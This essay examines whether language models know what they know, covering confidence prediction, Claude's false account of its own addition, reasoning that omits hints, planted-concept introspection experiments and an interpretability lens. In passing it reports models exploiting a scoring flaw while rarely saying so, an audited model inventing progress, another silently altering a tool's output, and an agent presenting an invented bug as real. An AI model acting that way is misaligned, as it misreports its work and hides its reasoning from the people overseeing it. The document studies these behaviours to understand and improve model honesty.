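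Colin Radford described the opposite case in *Knowledge—By Examples*, published the same year. Jean is sure he knows no English history. In a quiz, he guesses 1603 for the year Elizabeth I died, and he is right. He gets other dates right too, and then remembers he once had to learn them. Radford concluded that Jean had known the date without believing that he did. If Jean had answered "I don't know", he would have been wrong about himself but not lying, since he believed what he said. David Armstrong replied that Jean did believe the date, though unconsciously. That would not make Jean a liar either, because he didn't know he held the belief.

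The student is aware that she has the word but can't produce it, while Jean produces the date but isn't aware that he has it. A language model could resemble the student for some facts and Jean for others.

### Predicting whether an answer will come

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, gave early evidence that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. The researchers added a component to a model and trained that component to read a question and output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and counted the correct ones. If 12 were correct, the component learned to output about 0.4.

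After training on trivia questions, the component could, to a significant degree, distinguish the mathematics and programming questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these subjects, so a forecast of 70 percent did not mean that the model would be right 70 percent of the time. Kadavath and colleagues also compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This is useful evidence because forecasts based only on how hard a question looked would be equally accurate for both models. However, the effect was small, and the researchers claimed only partial generalization.

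P(IK) predicts whether the model will say the correct answer, which limits what it can show about latent knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found facts that a probe could identify although the model never gave them in 1,000 samples. For those facts, the ideal P(IK) is close to zero, so a model that predicted its own answers perfectly would say "I don't know" even though it held the answer.

A later Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced part of the process by which Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question. Some components favour declining by default, and others suppress them when a name is familiar. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. The suppression can misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named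 one he did not write. If familiarity with a name decides whether the model answers, it might also decline a question about an obscure person when it has stored the fact, which would put it in Jean's position.

A direct way to look for such cases is to ask a model whether it knows an answer and, separately, to ask for the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses such pairs of prompts in English, Chinese and Korean. A "no" to the first question and a correct reply to the second would reproduce Radford's example, unless the reply was a lucky guess. A "yes" and a wrong answer are harder to interpret. The model may be overconfident, or it may hold the answer and fail to retrieve it, like the student with "sextant" on the tip of her tongue.

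Other evidence suggests that models lack privileged self-knowledge. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models to judge which sentences were grammatical, then compared these judgements with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. If a model could inspect its own knowledge of grammar, its judgements should agree better with its own probabilities than with those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage.

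### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a clear example of a model giving a false account of its own processing. The researchers asked for the sum of 36 and 59, and the model answered 95. They traced the computation along two main paths. One estimated that the total was somewhere in the low nineties. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total must end in 5. Combining these results gave 95.

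The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method works, but they found no sign that the model had used it.

A user who believes this account forms a false belief about the model, and other users would presumably get similar explanations, so the broad sense of deception may apply. The narrow sense requires a purpose, which is hard to find here. Christiano's argument about raters suggests one possibility. Raters cannot see the computation, so training may favour explanations that sound right. A simpler explanation is that training adjusted the model's weights until its sums came out right, and the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying. Nothing in that process required the two abilities to be connected.

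Claude 3.5 Haiku's error seems to have come from a lack of access to its own process of addition rather than a lack of words. Polanyi's witnesses could not describe how they recognised a face, but this method of addition takes only a sentence to describe, and the model had the vocabulary to say that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

The best name for the false account is confabulation, which in psychology means filling a gap in self-knowledge with a plausible story and believing it. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite this experiment when they discuss Claude's addition in *External commentary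 on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They suspect that models and people share this split between acting and explaining, but consider it insufficiently documented in models.

Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the first possibility Demski raised for GPT-3, a model whose explanations are not connected to its reasons. Unlike that model, Haiku was good at both adding and explaining, which makes its false explanation easier to believe.

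The question "How did you get that?" is ambiguous, though, because it can be taken as a request for a justification of the answer or for a report of how it was reached. A pupil who knows her times tables may reply by showing why the answer is right, and nobody would accuse her of inventing a memory. To tell which of the two a model is giving, a tester could have it add once without writing out any steps and once by writing out the carrying. If the model gives the same explanation both times, the explanation doesn't depend on how it did the sum.

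### Hints that changed the answer

Models that reason in writing before they answer seem to offer a better record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete that record is. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A and an answer hidden in data attached to the question. When a model switched to the suggested answer after being given the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

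Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

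These rates are for models from early 2025, and they vary a good deal with the hint. James Chua and Owain Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model that did not reason first. Later that year, METR reported that models nearly always wrote out their use of a hint when it required them to work through several steps. Written reasoning thus seems more complete when the model needs it to reach its answer.

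Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint in the prompt shows that the hint changed the answer. It doesn't show that the model detected this influence, so a model that doesn't mention the hint may be unaware of the influence or concealing it. Mentioning the hint wouldn't prove self-knowledge either, because the model can read the prompt and might mention every hint in it, including those that make no difference. A model would show evidence of self-knowledge if it reported a hint's influence more often when the hint changed its answer than when an equally conspicuous hint did not.

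### Planted concepts

Researchers can avoid this problem by adding something to a model's internal states that appears nowhere in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports such experiments on Claude models from 2025 and earlier. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's internal states just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its states, and asked whether it noticed one.

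A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected something before mentioning the concept, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer what was planted by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and layer. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials with nothing planted, so the upper 95 percent bound on its false alarm rate is about 3 percent. Planting concepts did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

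In some failures, the model denied noticing a concept that had influenced its reply. For example, after Lindsey planted the concept "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

A model's denial is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an experimenter plants a concept in half of the trials, and the model notices a fifth of the planted concepts and never raises a false alarm. Its reports of a planted concept are then always correct, but when it reports nothing, the chance that the experimenter planted one falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

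Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell which outputs it intended. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, then asked about it, and the model called it an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's states before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for choosing it. The model apparently used its earlier states to judge whether it had intended the word. This is some evidence of self-monitoring, though it also shows that a sincere-sounding claim about intention can be false.

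Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, not rely on reading the model's own output, and come from an internal representation of that state as the model's own. The successful trials with planted concepts provide good evidence for the first three. The evidence for the fourth is indirect, as he acknowledges. A model asked what it is thinking about might answer "love" only because the planted concept made that word more likely. Answering whether it notices anything unusual requires a further step, but the answer does not show what internal representation it came from.

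In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report the effect outside Lindsey's original set-up, with moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as the trained assistant, and they conclude that assistant training largely brings the ability out. Lindsey's results support this conclusion, since none of the models he tested before assistant training detected planted concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

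Harvey Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the detection effect in large open models and found that detecting a planted concept is partly separate from identifying it. The models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably name the concept, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". This looks a little like the tip-of-the-tongue state, but Brown and McNeill's students had partial information about the missing word, while a guess of "apple" may contain no information about the planted concept. The results also suggest that the models may detect that their states are abnormal without being able to examine what those states contain. Such a mechanism might never respond to a fact that a model learned in training, because that fact is not an anomaly.

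### The part of a concept that reaches speech

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a more direct study of which information a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that dispose Claude to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method extends the logit lens, which applies a model's last step to an earlier layer. They first measured how a small change in the internal state h at layer ℓ affects the final states at the same and later tokens, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J(ℓ). The scores for each word are then

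scores(ℓ) = W · normalize(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)),

where W is again the model's own final multiplication. The averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts, as opposed to what it is about to say in this one. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and the space of states made from a small number of these word patterns the J-space.

To test whether the J-space affects what a model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variance. When they swapped that part for the matching part of another concept's pattern, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder did this in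 5 percent of trials, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

So most of what a model represents about a concept has little direct influence on what it can say about it. A probe takes in the whole state, so it can read any of that information. This may explain why a probe sometimes ranks the right answer first when the model never says it. The probe may be reading a part of the state that doesn't affect what the model says. One could test this by splitting the probe from *Inside-Out* in the same way and checking which part does the ranking.

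In another experiment, Claude continued passages with fixed-width lines, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written so that it can break each line in the right place. Claude placed the breaks well, but no number appeared in the lens, and changing the J-space's number patterns did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and Claude answered "46". Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to "65". The results were similar across eleven passages.

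Here the model used information before it was in a reportable form, and put it into that form when someone asked. Information outside the J-space can therefore sometimes be put into words, but a question won't always bring it in. Claude's method of addition, for example, may stay outside even when someone asks about it. In a harder arithmetic problem, though, the lens showed Claude Opus 4.5's intermediate results in the right order: 21, 42, 49. So a model may be able to report its intermediate results but misdescribe how it gets from one to the next.

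How recall depends on the J-space is less clear. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve it. But when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest patterns in the J-space, Claude's score on TriviaQA, which requires it to produce answers, fell well below that of a smaller model. Its score on MMLU, where it chooses from several options, hardly changed. This resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it out of a list. However, trivia questions often combine several clues, so the lower TriviaQA score may partly reflect impaired inference.

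The lens also revealed information that the model held in a reportable form but left out. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research, and the auditor returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. While Claude was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Claude then ignored the results and reported progress it had made up. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without telling the user, and "secret" appeared immediately after the wrong output. These are better candidates for withholding than the addition example, because the model was disposed to put the relevant concept into words. But these words don't establish that the model had a plan. In the second case, "hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything, which the researchers attribute to instructions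 that described tool calls as private.

### Whether access is self-knowledge

The main objection to reading these results as self-knowledge is that a model can have information available to report without knowing that it does. A person can say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without first thinking about what she remembers. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes, but not usually, found words in the lens that described mental activity, such as "thinking". They leave open whether the J-space represents the model's own states or only holds information about the world in a more accessible form.

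The most relevant experiment, proposed by Dehaene and Naccache, would test whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. This would be a counterpart to the human "feeling of knowing". In response, Gurnee and colleagues reported a related finding that when they told Claude to avoid thinking about something and it failed, "damn" and other words about failure appeared in the lens. That suggests Claude can register some errors, but noticing that it hasn't recalled a fact is a very different task.

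A second objection is that the method guarantees some connection with speech, because the lens selects patterns by their influence on words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and their stronger evidence is that the same patterns also affect silent reasoning. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" while Claude worked out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the answer changed from 8 to 6. But the lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss concepts that the model could describe in a phrase. In their part of the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some representations are especially accessible but doubt that these form a single system.

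Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, so independent checks are valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, reports in the same commentary that his group replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping concepts had a positive but weak effect on what the model reported. The group could not replicate the experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic, which he thinks may be because it made mistakes or because the model is less capable.

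### What honesty could ask

A model should have to report that its answer may fall short of what it holds, when it can detect this. This is fairer than requiring it to disclose everything it holds, a rule Jean would break because he didn't know that he knew a date. The student with "sextant" on the tip of her tongue meets the fairer rule by saying that she knows the word but can't produce it. Similarly, a model could say that it recognises the subject but can't retrieve the name, and suggest that the user let it reason for longer or give it some possible answers.

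Such a warning is useful only if it depends on what the model holds, since users learn nothing from a warning attached to every answer. A procedure that the psychologist Joseph Hart devised for people in 1965 could test this in a model. He asked general knowledge questions, had people judge whether they would recognise each answer they couldn't recall, and then gave them a choice of answers. Their judgements predicted which ones they recognised. A tester using this procedure on a model could also have a second model of similar ability predict the first one's results. If the first model's judgements were no more accurate than the second's predictions, they would probably reflect how hard the questions looked.

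The judgements needn't be perfect to be useful. In an invented example, a model misses 100 questions but holds the answers to 12 of them. It gives a warning on 6 of those 12 and on 9 of the other 88. When a user sees the warning, the chance that the model holds the answer is 40 percent (6 of 15), up from 12 percent.

Some evidence suggests that training can make a model more willing to disclose what it can already detect. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. On a scale where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The model could read the fabrication in the transcript,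 so the training did not need to give it any new insight into itself.

If a model cannot detect that it holds a fact, it cannot truthfully warn users that it does, however willing it is. The developer can still measure how often this happens, using probes or the kind of reasoning that recovered many of GPT-5's stored facts, and can tell users that the model's "I don't know" sometimes means only that it failed to recall the answer.
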